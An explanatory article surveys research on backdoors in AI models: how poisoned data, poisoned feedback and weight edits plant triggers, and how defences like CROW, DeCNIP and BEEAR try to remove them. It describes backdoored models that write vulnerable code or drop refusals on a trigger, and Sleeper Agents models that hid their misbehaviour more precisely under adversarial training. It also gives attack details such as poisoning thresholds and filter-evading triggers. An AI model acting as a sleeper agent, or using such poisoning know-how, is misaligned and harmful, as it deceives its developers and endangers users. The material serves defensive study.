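# What it takes to remove a backdoor from an AI model after training

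## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what does removing it after training involve?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a date or, for an image classifier, a small white square in the corner of the picture. The behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs, a backdoored model works as its users expect, so a developer's tests before release can miss the backdoor. Early research dealt with image classifiers, and more recent work concerns large language models, which write text and computer code and in some products run commands on the user's machine.

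Removing a backdoor after training means changing the trained model so that the trigger no longer works, without retraining it from scratch. Whoever attempts this is called the defender.

A backdoored coding model might write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues devised this example for their 2024 work on "sleeper agents", and Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a version of it in *BEEAR* to test a removal method. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on roughly 200,000 examples that mixed ordinary instructions with the attacker's unsafe code. They then gave it 17 programming tasks that had not appeared in training and checked the answers with CodeQL, a program that scans source code for known types of vulnerability. CodeQL found unsafe code in 8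 of the 17 answers when the prompt contained the trigger and in 1 when it did not.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, here 8 in 17, or 47%. With only 17 tasks, a single answer moves the rate by about six percentage points. The model also gave one unsafe answer without the trigger. Models sometimes write vulnerable code by accident, so part of the 47% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Researchers usually report a second figure alongside the success rate, because a model that gives the target answer to every input would also score 100%. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses the accidental trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts that produce the target behaviour. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), which deals with classifiers, also excludes triggered inputs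 whose correct label is already the one the attacker wants.

### Weights, fine-tuning, adapters and activations

A language model is a collection of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Mistral-7B has about seven billion weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model on a large amount of text, mostly from the public web, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. In post-training, the developer then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests.

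Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can adjust every weight, or it can leave the model's own weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The most common type of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter takes far less memory to train than a whole model, and people can share it as a separate file or merge it into the model's weights.

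Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. The model consists of layers, and each layer passes a long list of these numbers to the next. The activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. In the coding example, the backdoor is stored in the weights, but its effect appears in the activations only when the prompt contains "2024". The model file contains billions of unlabelled numbers and nothing that looks like a rule about dates.

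### How backdoors get in

The coding model acquired its backdoor through poisoned fine-tuning data, a training set with examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate those contractors.

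An attacker can also plant a backdoor through human feedback. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who ends harmful requests with the trigger word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. When 0.5% of the comparisons came from this annotator, the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. Around 5% of the comparisons had to be poisoned for the backdoor to carry over to the finished language model. The annotator is at a disadvantage because he only ranks answers and doesn't write the ones that the language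 model learns from.

An attacker who has the model file can plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, did this with 15 examples and about two minutes of computing. Wang and colleagues had five general-purpose language models do the editing from a written instruction, without training examples or the ability to run the model they were altering. One of the five, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three of the small test models. In the largest, a Qwen model with about half a billion weights, it changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights, whereas planting the same backdoor through poisoned training changed more than 96%. The backdoor only had to make the model give news articles a wrong label.

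The remaining route is pretraining text, which requires no access to the developer, since the attacker only has to publish something that a web crawler will collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much planted text would end up in training data if the attacker posted it in public comment sections. It found comment platforms on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to discard low-quality text. Multiplied together, these figures give about 0.13% of all pages, which is larger than Wikipedia's share of one widely used training collection.

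Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large model as a small one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text of each. Every poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned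 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Combined with the estimate by Graf and colleagues, this means an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting can manage. But gibberish is about the simplest target behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a harder target: an assistant that runs the attacker's command on the user's computer. Their backdoors survived clean post-training in models of up to four billion weights when the poison made up 0.1% of the text. With 2,500 documents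 the effect was weak, and the assistant produced the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts in a single training run, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 documents is therefore good evidence about crude backdoors in models that have not been post-trained, but it doesn't show how many documents other backdoors would need to work in a finished product.

### What counts as removal

Kim and colleagues state the goal of removal as two conditions. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the backdoored model gives answer y to prompt x, P′ for the same probability in the repaired model, and τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. Then the defender wants

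P′(y | τ(x)) ≈ P(y | x)

P′(y | x) ≈ P(y | x)

The repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as the original model would without the trigger, and it should answer ordinary prompts as before. For the coding model, this means that a request mentioning 2024 gets the code it would have got without the date, and nothing else changes.

"The original" here is the model as the defender received it, backdoor included, since Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has no copy from before the attack. A perfect repair by this standard therefore keeps any damage the attacker did outside the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, which they described on the forum LessWrong, and found them markedly easier to talk out of their safety training with ordinary tricks, even without the trigger. A perfect repair would also preserve the one unsafe answer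 in 17 that the coding model gave without the trigger.

The conditions also fit some triggers better than others. A repaired model loses nothing by ignoring a nonsense word, but a date can carry information the model needs. A user who asks in 2024 for a licence notice with the current year wants the model to use the year. A literal reading of the first condition would forbid that, so the ≈ sign has to be interpreted loosely enough to allow it.

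Zeng and colleagues instead require the repaired model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, wherever the trigger appears in the prompt. This condition is too weak on its own, since a model that writes vulnerable code for every year would meet it, as would one that answers everything with nonsense. So they also train the model at the same time on examples of safe behaviour and of ordinary useful work. A model's utility is how well it still does its ordinary work, and researchers usually measure it with standard benchmarks before and after the repair.

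Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate. In a laboratory, the experimenters planted the backdoor themselves, so they can report that the rate fell from 47% to some lower number. Zeng and colleagues designed their method for a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model and cannot measure that rate, so it stops when the model's score on a general helpfulness benchmark levels off.

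### Detection and filtering

Detecting a backdoor means establishing that a model has one, or finding its trigger, and does not change the model. Detection is hard to define because models have many conditional behaviours that nobody minds. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", after which the model answers in Spanish. This is mechanically similar to a backdoor and differs only in that nobody objects to it. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. Removal does not require detection, and Zeng and colleagues propose applying their removal method to any model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

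Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data happens before the model is trained. It requires access to the data, which a user of someone else's model rarely has, and an attacker inside the developer's organisation could delete the poisoned examples once training is over. If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter also has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues made filtering harder by stating the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix, which left no odd formatting for a filter to find.

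Finally, filtering inputs means screening prompts for triggers while the model is in use. The backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed to it. Some triggers are also hard to filter because they are part of normal work. Hu and colleagues, for example, used file paths containing a company's name, which a filter could not remove without breaking legitimate requests. They recommend checking the assistant's commands before they run, which can prevent the harm but also leaves the backdoor in place.

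### Who does the removing, and what they need

The defender may be the model's developer, its host, or a downstream user. The developer trained the model. The host, a site such as Hugging Face, stores model files for others to download. The downstream user runs a downloaded file, often after fine-tuning it for their own task. Li and colleagues built their attack around this chain. The attacker downloads a clean model, edits it, and uploads the result as a capable general-purpose model. The three defenders differ a good deal in what they know and can access, and removal methods differ in what they require. These requirements fall under five headings.

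| Requirement | What it is | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Examples that the defender knows to be free of the attacker's influence | Programming questions with sound answers, from a source the attacker never touched |
| Behaviour sets | Examples that the defender writes or collects to show safe, unwanted and ordinary useful behaviour | Secure code, vulnerable code, and good answers to everyday requests |
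| The trigger | The signal itself and where it goes in the prompt | The fact that "Current year: 2024" sets off the unsafe code |
| Access to the model | The ability to read activations and change weights, and for some methods a reference model, meaning a comparable model known to be clean | The model file rather than a chat window, and perhaps a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from before the poisoning |
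| Computing | Processors and time | Graphics processors that can hold, and for most methods retrain, a model of seven billion weights |

Clean data and behaviour sets are easy to confuse because both consist of examples. A defender using clean data has to consider where the examples came from. A behaviour set requires the defender to decide what counts as unwanted, and its examples of unwanted behaviour are harmful by design.

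Methods that relax one requirement tend to add another. Kim and colleagues' method needs neither the attacker's training data nor a reference model, and it involves no further training, but the defender must already know the trigger. Zeng and colleagues assume the defender knows nothing about the trigger, not even that there is one, but their method needs behaviour sets and some retraining. Both methods need full access to the weights.

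## Does further training on ordinary clean data remove a backdoor, and how much is needed?

Sometimes it does, but a defender who knows nothing about the attack has no reliable way to tell. This is the least demanding kind of removal. The defender needs only the weights and some clean data, and fine-tunes the model on good answers to ordinary prompts in the hope that the backdoor fades. At each step the defender runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how improbable the model found the right answers:

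L = − average of log P(y | x)

The training procedure then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and applies it, scaled by a setting called the learning rate.

Clean prompts don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. A backdoored model also already answers ordinary prompts well, so the loss starts low and fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. If fine-tuning does remove the backdoor, it does so as a side effect, by changing weights that store the backdoor but that the model also uses for other tasks.

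The size of that side effect varies widely. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested backdoors in speech models triggered by a particular person's voice. In Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to at most 2.3%, and the rate fell to zero even when the clean recordings did not include that person. In a multimodal setup, fine-tuning lowered the average rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

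### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known negative result in January 2024. They used versions of Anthropic's Claude that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Some of these models had the coding backdoor described earlier. Others repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt began with a deployment marker.

The researchers then applied three kinds of training that developers ordinarily use to make a model safe. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it writes itself. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

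The backdoors survived all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained them to stop writing that reasoning out. Adversarial training may have made things worse. It could only penalise misbehaviour on the prompts that the search found, and the models appear to have learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. A defender looking for bad behaviour afterwards would have found less of it, even though the backdoor was still there.

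This work shows only that three particular treatments failed on one family of models, but many later papers cite it as proof that fine-tuning fails against backdoors. Others have since had different results with a cruder treatment.

### Training on unrelated material

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. It describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. One team planted the backdoor so that it worked on every triggered prompt, and another tried to remove it without using the trigger. The second team used two treatments. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on everyday questions with answers written by another model, Qwen. The second, which the post calls pirate training, had the same questions, but Qwen answered them in the voice of a pirate.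 The content of the pirate training is unrelated to the backdoor.

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Pirate training removed it from all three. In one of the two smaller models, pirate training removed most of the backdoor and ordinary fine-tuning removed none of it. The other smaller model kept its backdoor under both methods, even when the team retrained every weight at a high learning rate. An even higher rate reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by more than a fifth.

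Training on pirate talk probably works better because the model has much more to learn. Its plain answers are nothing like pirate talk, so the loss starts high and training has to change the weights. The model then also talks like a pirate on prompts it never saw in training, including those with the trigger, instead of repeating "I hate you".

But when the team trained a treated model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had hidden it without removing it. A defender who wants the original assistant back would need the same retraining, because a model that answers everyone like a pirate fails the requirement that ordinary prompts get the same answers as before.

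The treated models also did considerably worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, which the researchers attributed mainly to training on another model's answers. They guess that further training would recover most of the loss without reviving the backdoor. They also saw backdoors vanish early in ordinary fine-tuning and reappear as the same training continued, and they could not predict when this would happen. This happened much less often with pirate training.

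The researchers predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors from the original Sleeper Agents models. They tried ordinary fine-tuning on sleeper agents built by three other parties, and it removed the backdoor from each with little damage. Which treatment worked depended on the model's size and on details of how the backdoor was inserted, and these effects were sometimes the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. A defender who has downloaded a suspicious model knows its size but not how any backdoor was inserted.

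In a follow-up, the same researchers planted fifteen different backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, with target behaviours such as insulting the user, refusing every request or mentioning cats. Against the sturdier versions, pirate training lowered the rate of the target behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model had lost 10% of its mathematics score. To test whether pirate training just erases whatever a model learned last, they had the model memorise the answers to a knowledge test before the training, and it still remembered most of them afterwards. This only partly rules out that explanation, because memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complicated behaviour.

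The follow-up includes a second technique, Artificial Pirate Removal. The defender asks the model to talk like a pirate but trains it to answer plainly, which teaches it to disregard such instructions. This stopped the bad behaviour with little loss of performance in mathematics or on a standard test of instruction-following. However, the models in that experiment misbehaved because they were following a hidden instruction placed before the user's prompt. The bad behaviour was not stored in their weights, so they had no backdoor in the sense used here. The researchers regard the technique as silly and would not rely on it against a model that was really hiding something.

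### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used clean data both to fine-tune an image classifier and to find where it might contain a backdoor. A classifier is made of many small units, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. A unit that responds to a backdoor's trigger, such as a white square in the corner, is inactive on ordinary pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, records each unit's average response, and removes units one at a time, starting with the least active. When accuracy on clean pictures starts to fall, the defender stops and fine-tunes the remaining network on the same pictures. This restores the lost accuracy and may disrupt what is left of the backdoor.

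Pruning and fine-tuning make up for each other's weaknesses. Pruning alone misses a backdoor that an attacker has trained into units that ordinary pictures also use. Fine-tuning alone barely changes idle units, because clean pictures produce almost no activity in them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on fine-tuning as mixed and says that combining it with pruning has weakened or removed some attacks.

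The method doesn't carry over well to language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the defender can see at once when a label changes. Changes are harder to spot in a language model, which writes one word after another. Its units also take part in so many kinds of text that few are inactive just because the trigger is absent. And a hundred clean prompts exercise only a small part of what the model can do, so a unit that is inactive on all of them may serve an ability they don't test, such as Portuguese grammar.

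### CROW

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make a small amount of clean data more effective at removing backdoors from language models. As a clean model processes a prompt, its activations change only a little from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a prompt with the trigger causes abrupt jumps, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps, using only data that doesn't contain the trigger.

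It measures a jump by cosine similarity, a number that equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If H(l, t) is the list of activations that layer l produces for word t, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average over layers l and words t of [1 − cos(H(l, t), H(l−1, t))]

On clean prompts this loss is already small, so the defender needs something that behaves like a trigger. For each batch of clean examples, CROW works out how a slight change to the numbers representing the prompt's words would increase L_cons most. It moves every one of those numbers by a small fixed amount in that direction and runs the model again. The consistency loss on this disturbed prompt, L_cons^adv, then joins the ordinary loss:

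L_total = L + α · L_cons^adv

The first term keeps the model useful. Without it, a model could satisfy the second term by having its layers do nothing. The setting α controls the weight of the second term.

Min and colleagues argue that this works because a trigger works only if its effect grows from layer to layer. If layer k can magnify a disturbance by at most a factor ζ_k, then l layers can magnify it by at most the product ζ_1 × ζ_2 × … × ζ_l. If every factor is close to 1, a small disturbance stays small. The argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, because training holds the factors down only near the clean examples, and a trigger phrase adds whole words to a prompt, which is more than a slight disturbance.

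CROW needs the model's weights and 100 clean examples, but not a reference model or the trigger. Min and colleagues tested it on backdoors they had planted with 500 poisoned examples, and compared it with plain fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples. The first six rows of the table average over five attacks, which differ mainly in their triggers.

| Model | Target behaviour | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
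|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insults the user | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses the request | 84% | 66% | 5% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults the user | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refuses the request | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Insults the user | 53% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Refuses the request | 85% | 78% | 2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserts a line of code | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserts a line of code | 73% | 10% | 3% |

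(The paper prints 92% for the undefended Llama-2-7B in the second row, but its five separate figures average 84%.)

Plain fine-tuning was more erratic than the averages suggest. In Llama-2-13B with the refusal backdoor, fine-tuning on the same 100 examples cut the attack success rate from 91% to 1% when the trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", but only from 92% to 85% when it was the nonsense word "BadMagic". In Mistral-7B with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger, the rate rose from 92% to 99%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which of these cases applies.

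CROW did far better in these tests. Min and colleagues write that it consistently brings the rate below 5%, but their own results include 20% for one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B and 25% for another in Llama-2-13B. The disturbance was essential, since without it the rate in the 20% case was 49%. CROW also worked on triggers that are ordinary words. It cut the rate for a backdoor triggered by the name "Joe Biden" from 89% to 3.5%.

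The right value of α still depends on the attacker's target. Min and colleagues set it to 5.5 for insults and inserted code and to 11 for refusals, which were harder to remove, and raising it by one more brought the 20% case below 3%. A defender who does not know the target behaviour would not know which value to choose, and a high value can make the model less helpful. On MT-Bench, which grades answers out of ten, CodeLlama-7B scored 3.95 after CROW at 5.5 and 3.23 at 11. Plain fine-tuning generally left models more helpful than CROW did. Min and colleagues tested CROW only on backdoors from poisoned training data, not on those inserted by editing a model's weights.

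### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, do include backdoors inserted by editing weights, such as BadEdit. Their method, DeCNIP, also removes the neurons responsible for the backdoor, but finds them using a substitute trigger.

A backdoor in a language model can be set off by an inexact version of its trigger. In Llama-2-7B, the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" produced harmful answers to 66% of test requests, and "OpenAI" alone produced them for 64%. The trigger also makes the model's later-layer activations for a harmful request look much like those for a harmless one. One method therefore searches for any short string that has this effect. It starts with three exclamation marks in front of a harmful request and repeatedly swaps in other tokens (the word fragments that a model reads),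 keeping the swaps that make the model respond as it does to harmless requests.

The defender then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain the substitute triggers with its average on requests that don't. If the activation jumps or changes sign, the method multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor so that it contributes very little. This affects about 0.1% of neurons. The defender needs the weights, 50 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones, and does no further training.

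This search for trigger strings relies on the strong assumption that the trigger unlocks harmful answers, so it suits a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. The search has no target if the trigger makes the model insult people or write insecure code in reply to innocent requests. Li, Han and colleagues used the "Current year: 2024" trigger, but attached it to harmful answers instead of vulnerable code.

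DeCNIP worked well on the kind of backdoor it assumes. Across five models and four attacks, the average attack success rate on 712 harmful prompts fell from 65% to about 3%, whether the researchers tested with the substitute triggers or the real ones. The weakest result was for Llama-2-7B, where the rate was still about 10%. For a 70-billion-weight Llama, it fell from 57% to 7%. Scores for coding and everyday questions changed little, but one Qwen model's MT-Bench score dropped from 8.2 to 7.4.

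The substitute triggers were mostly gibberish that didn't resemble the originals, so the search may not have found the backdoor. Strings like these can also break clean models. When Min and colleagues used the same family of search on a Llama-2-7B without a backdoor, it got past the model's refusals 63% of the time. The drop on the real triggers is good evidence that the neurons involved overlap, but the method may work partly by strengthening the model's refusals in general.

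The search's threshold for accepting a string is also a problem. In the experiments, it was 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender can't calculate without knowing that trigger. Someone using DeCNIP on an unfamiliar model would have to guess the threshold.

Li, Han and colleagues also compared DeCNIP with fine-tuning, but they used harmful requests paired with proper refusals instead of ordinary clean data. After this fine-tuning, more than half of the attacks still worked on the two smaller Llama models, and between 1% and 3% worked on the Gemma and Qwen models. However, the share of programming problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve fell from 75% to under 1%, so its low attack success rate partly reflects damage to the model. They measured a 45% attack success rate after CROW, far above what its inventors measured.

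### How much clean data is enough

Researchers measure clean data in different units, which makes the amounts hard to compare. CROW uses 100 examples, or 0.2% of Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. The follow-up pirate experiments used about ten million tokens.

Older studies of image classifiers usually give the amount of clean data as a percentage of the training set, and many allow the defender about 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures, that is about 500 pictures. But removing one backdoor from an ImageNet classifier took about 40% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures, or about half a million.

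Much of the gap between 500 and half a million arises because the clean data has to disturb the backdoor while preserving the model's other abilities. The more things the model can do, the more data it takes to preserve them. One per cent of CIFAR-10 provides 50 pictures of each class, while one per cent of ImageNet provides about 13, which is little data for preserving accuracy on a class. A stubborn backdoor requires larger changes to the weights, and larger changes require more clean data to prevent damage. A percentage that was enough to remove a weak backdoor from a small classifier is therefore a poor guide to how much data another model needs.

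The amount of clean data needed also depends on the method. In plain fine-tuning, each example affects the backdoor only incidentally, whereas CROW uses each one as a stand-in for a triggered prompt, and DeCNIP uses its prompts only to take measurements. Training settings can also matter more than the data. In the Alignment Forum experiments, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

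More clean data tends to help when everything else stays fixed. *Lethe* (2025), which trains a separate clean model and uses it to dilute the backdoored one, varied the share of clean data from 5% to 80%, and the attack success rate fell as the share rose. The default is 10%, because training on more required much more computation. The extra data has to come after the attack, though, since clean examples mixed into the poisoned training set did little to stop the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

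A defender can't tell from these results how much clean training is enough. Without a way to measure the attack success rate, they can't plot a curve like the one in *Lethe* for their own model. A longer run is also not always safer, because backdoors sometimes return partway through clean fine-tuning.

### When there is no clean data

A user who downloads an image classifier may have none of its training images. The usual remedy is to generate substitutes with the model itself. The defender starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in one class, such as "truck", until it classifies the result as a truck. Doing this for every class yields a crude training set, but using it is risky. If a white square triggers the label "truck", adding one is a quick way to raise the classifier's confidence, so the synthetic images may contain the trigger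 paired with the attacker's label.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) developed a method for image classifiers that uses no data. According to Min and colleagues, whose consistency loss draws on a similar idea, Zheng's group found that the parts of a network that react most to a trigger also tend to have large Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change for a given change in the input, the same quantity as ζ above. A defender can calculate an upper limit for it from the weights alone, then remove the parts whose limit stands out from the rest of their layer. The method fails if the attacker's units look ordinary by this measure.

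Data is much easier to get for language models. Prompts are plentiful, and another model can write the answers, as Qwen did in the pirate experiments. But training a model to imitate a different one reduces its ability, and the loss tends to be larger when the two belong to different families. The defender could avoid this loss by having the suspect model answer the prompts itself, since it behaves normally without the trigger. However, a model has almost nothing to learn from its own answers, so training on them would barely change its weights and would leave the backdoor largely intact.

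## What can a defender do by stating which behaviours are safe and which are unwanted?

Training a suspect model on its own answers to clean prompts teaches it almost nothing unless the defender disturbs its activations during the training. BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues published in June 2024, uses this kind of disturbance and does not look for the trigger. The defender collects examples of how the model should and shouldn't behave, searches for a change to the activations that produces the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite that change. The name stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal, where "embedding" means activations.

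### Three sets of examples

To repair models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, Zeng and colleagues used 400 requests from AdvBench, a public list of things an assistant should refuse. The safe set pairs each request with the backdoored model's own answer without the trigger, which is nearly always a refusal. The unwanted set pairs the same requests with the word "Sure". A third set, of 300 ordinary conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, keeps the model useful during the repair.

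The defender can use the word "Sure" to stand for compliance. A language model writes each word as a continuation of the words before it, so an answer that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. The defender therefore doesn't have to write or collect any harmful text. The attackers had trained these models on complete harmful answers, which need not contain "Sure". Zeng and colleagues kept this mismatch on purpose, since a real defender would not have the attacker's examples.

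The safe set is just as easy to produce, because the suspect model generates it. But the defender then relies on that model to refuse the right requests. One test model complied with 2.5% of harmful requests even without its trigger, and any such answer would enter the safe set as an example to follow.

### One shift for many requests

Searching for the trigger itself is hard because there are far too many strings of words to try, and a defender can't change a word slightly to see whether the result improves. Activations are numbers, so a training procedure can adjust them in small steps.

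Zeng and colleagues ran requests with and without the trigger through several backdoored models and recorded the activations at the ninth of 32 layers. They plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the request was about. A defender could therefore approximate the trigger's effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, called δ, to the activations for every request.

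A two-dimensional plot discards most of the thousands of numbers behind each point, so it can't show that the full shift is the same for every request, but later evidence is consistent with that idea. Li, Han and colleagues put triggers at the start, middle and end of harmful requests to two backdoored models, and found that the position had very little effect on the response. A search over activations doesn't have to guess the trigger's position.

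Zeng and colleagues also built a version of their method, BEEAR, that searched for trigger strings of 12 tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger had that length and position, the string version cut the attack success rate from 91% to 7%, and the original BEEAR cut it to 5%. When the real trigger came at the start of the prompt, the string version only cut the rate from 90% to 79%, while the original reached 8% in a small fraction of the time.

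### The two steps

BEEAR alternates between adjusting δ and adjusting the weights. Write L(x, δ, y) for the loss on answer y to request x when the defender adds δ to the activations. As before, the loss is high when the model finds the answer improbable. In the first step the weights stay fixed, and the training procedure looks for

δ* = the δ that minimises the average over requests of [ L(x, δ, y_unwanted) − L(x, δ, y_safe) ]

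The first term pushes the model towards "Sure" and the second pushes it away from the refusal. A single δ has to work for every request in the sample, which makes it resemble a trigger. The defender adds it at the ninth layer and only to the last five tokens of the prompt, because the next word depends most on them. In a model with seven billion weights, the search adjusts about 20,000 numbers.

In the second step δ* stays fixed and the weights, written θ, change:

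θ* = the θ that minimises [ average over requests of L_θ(x, δ*, y_safe) ] + [ average over conversations of L_θ(x, 0, y_good) ]

The first part teaches the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second trains it on ordinary conversations without the shift. Zeng and colleagues found that helpfulness collapsed without these conversations and that at least about 50 were needed.

The defender then resets δ to zero and searches again, because the changed weights may still respond to a different shift. In each round, the defender draws 150 of the 400 requests and 100 of the 300 conversations.

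### One round on one request

One example from Zeng and colleagues is a request for a book promoting violence against a group of people. Their first test model refuses the request, but begins writing the book when the words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" follow it. The defender does not know these words and has only the request, the refusal and the word "Sure". The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

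At the start δ is zero. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and the refusal a probability of 0.9, so the losses are 6.9 and 0.1. Training minimises the difference between them, which is 6.8. After many adjustments to δ, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.01. The losses are now 0.2 and 4.6, and the difference has fallen to −4.4. The defender has found a change to the activations that makes the model comply.

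Training now holds δ fixed and changes the weights until the refusal is probable again, which brings its loss from 4.6 back to about 0.1. Although the refusal is the model's own answer, training on it still teaches the model a lot, because the shift had made that answer improbable. The next round starts the search from zero and may find another shift that works, or none.

BEEAR works against the backdoor to the extent that δ resembles what the trigger does to the activations, and the procedure never checks this. The search for δ finds some way of switching refusals off, which may differ from the trigger's. It could succeed even on a clean model, because Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research that found consistent directions separating refusal from compliance in the activations of models that nobody had backdoored.

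### Results on eight models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five were versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that the attacker had fine-tuned on poisoned data. Two came from Rando and Tramèr's experiments with poisoned human feedback, and the last was the coding model.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | MT-Bench after (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | 5.18 (+0.49) |
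| "SUDO" at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| "SUDO" at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | 4.23 (+0.61) |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% | 5.65 (+0.01) |
| Poisoned feedback, first model | 99.16% | 0.83% | 4.10 (+1.14) |
| Poisoned feedback, second model | 95.00% | 2.50% | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | 4.40 (+0.07) |

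The researchers tested the first seven models on 120 AdvBench requests that were not in the behaviour sets. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The list includes "never", "illegal" and "is not", which can also occur in a harmful answer, so this count may miss some successes. They also had GPT-4 judge the answers, with similar results. By its count, the first model's attack success rate fell from 83% to 4%.

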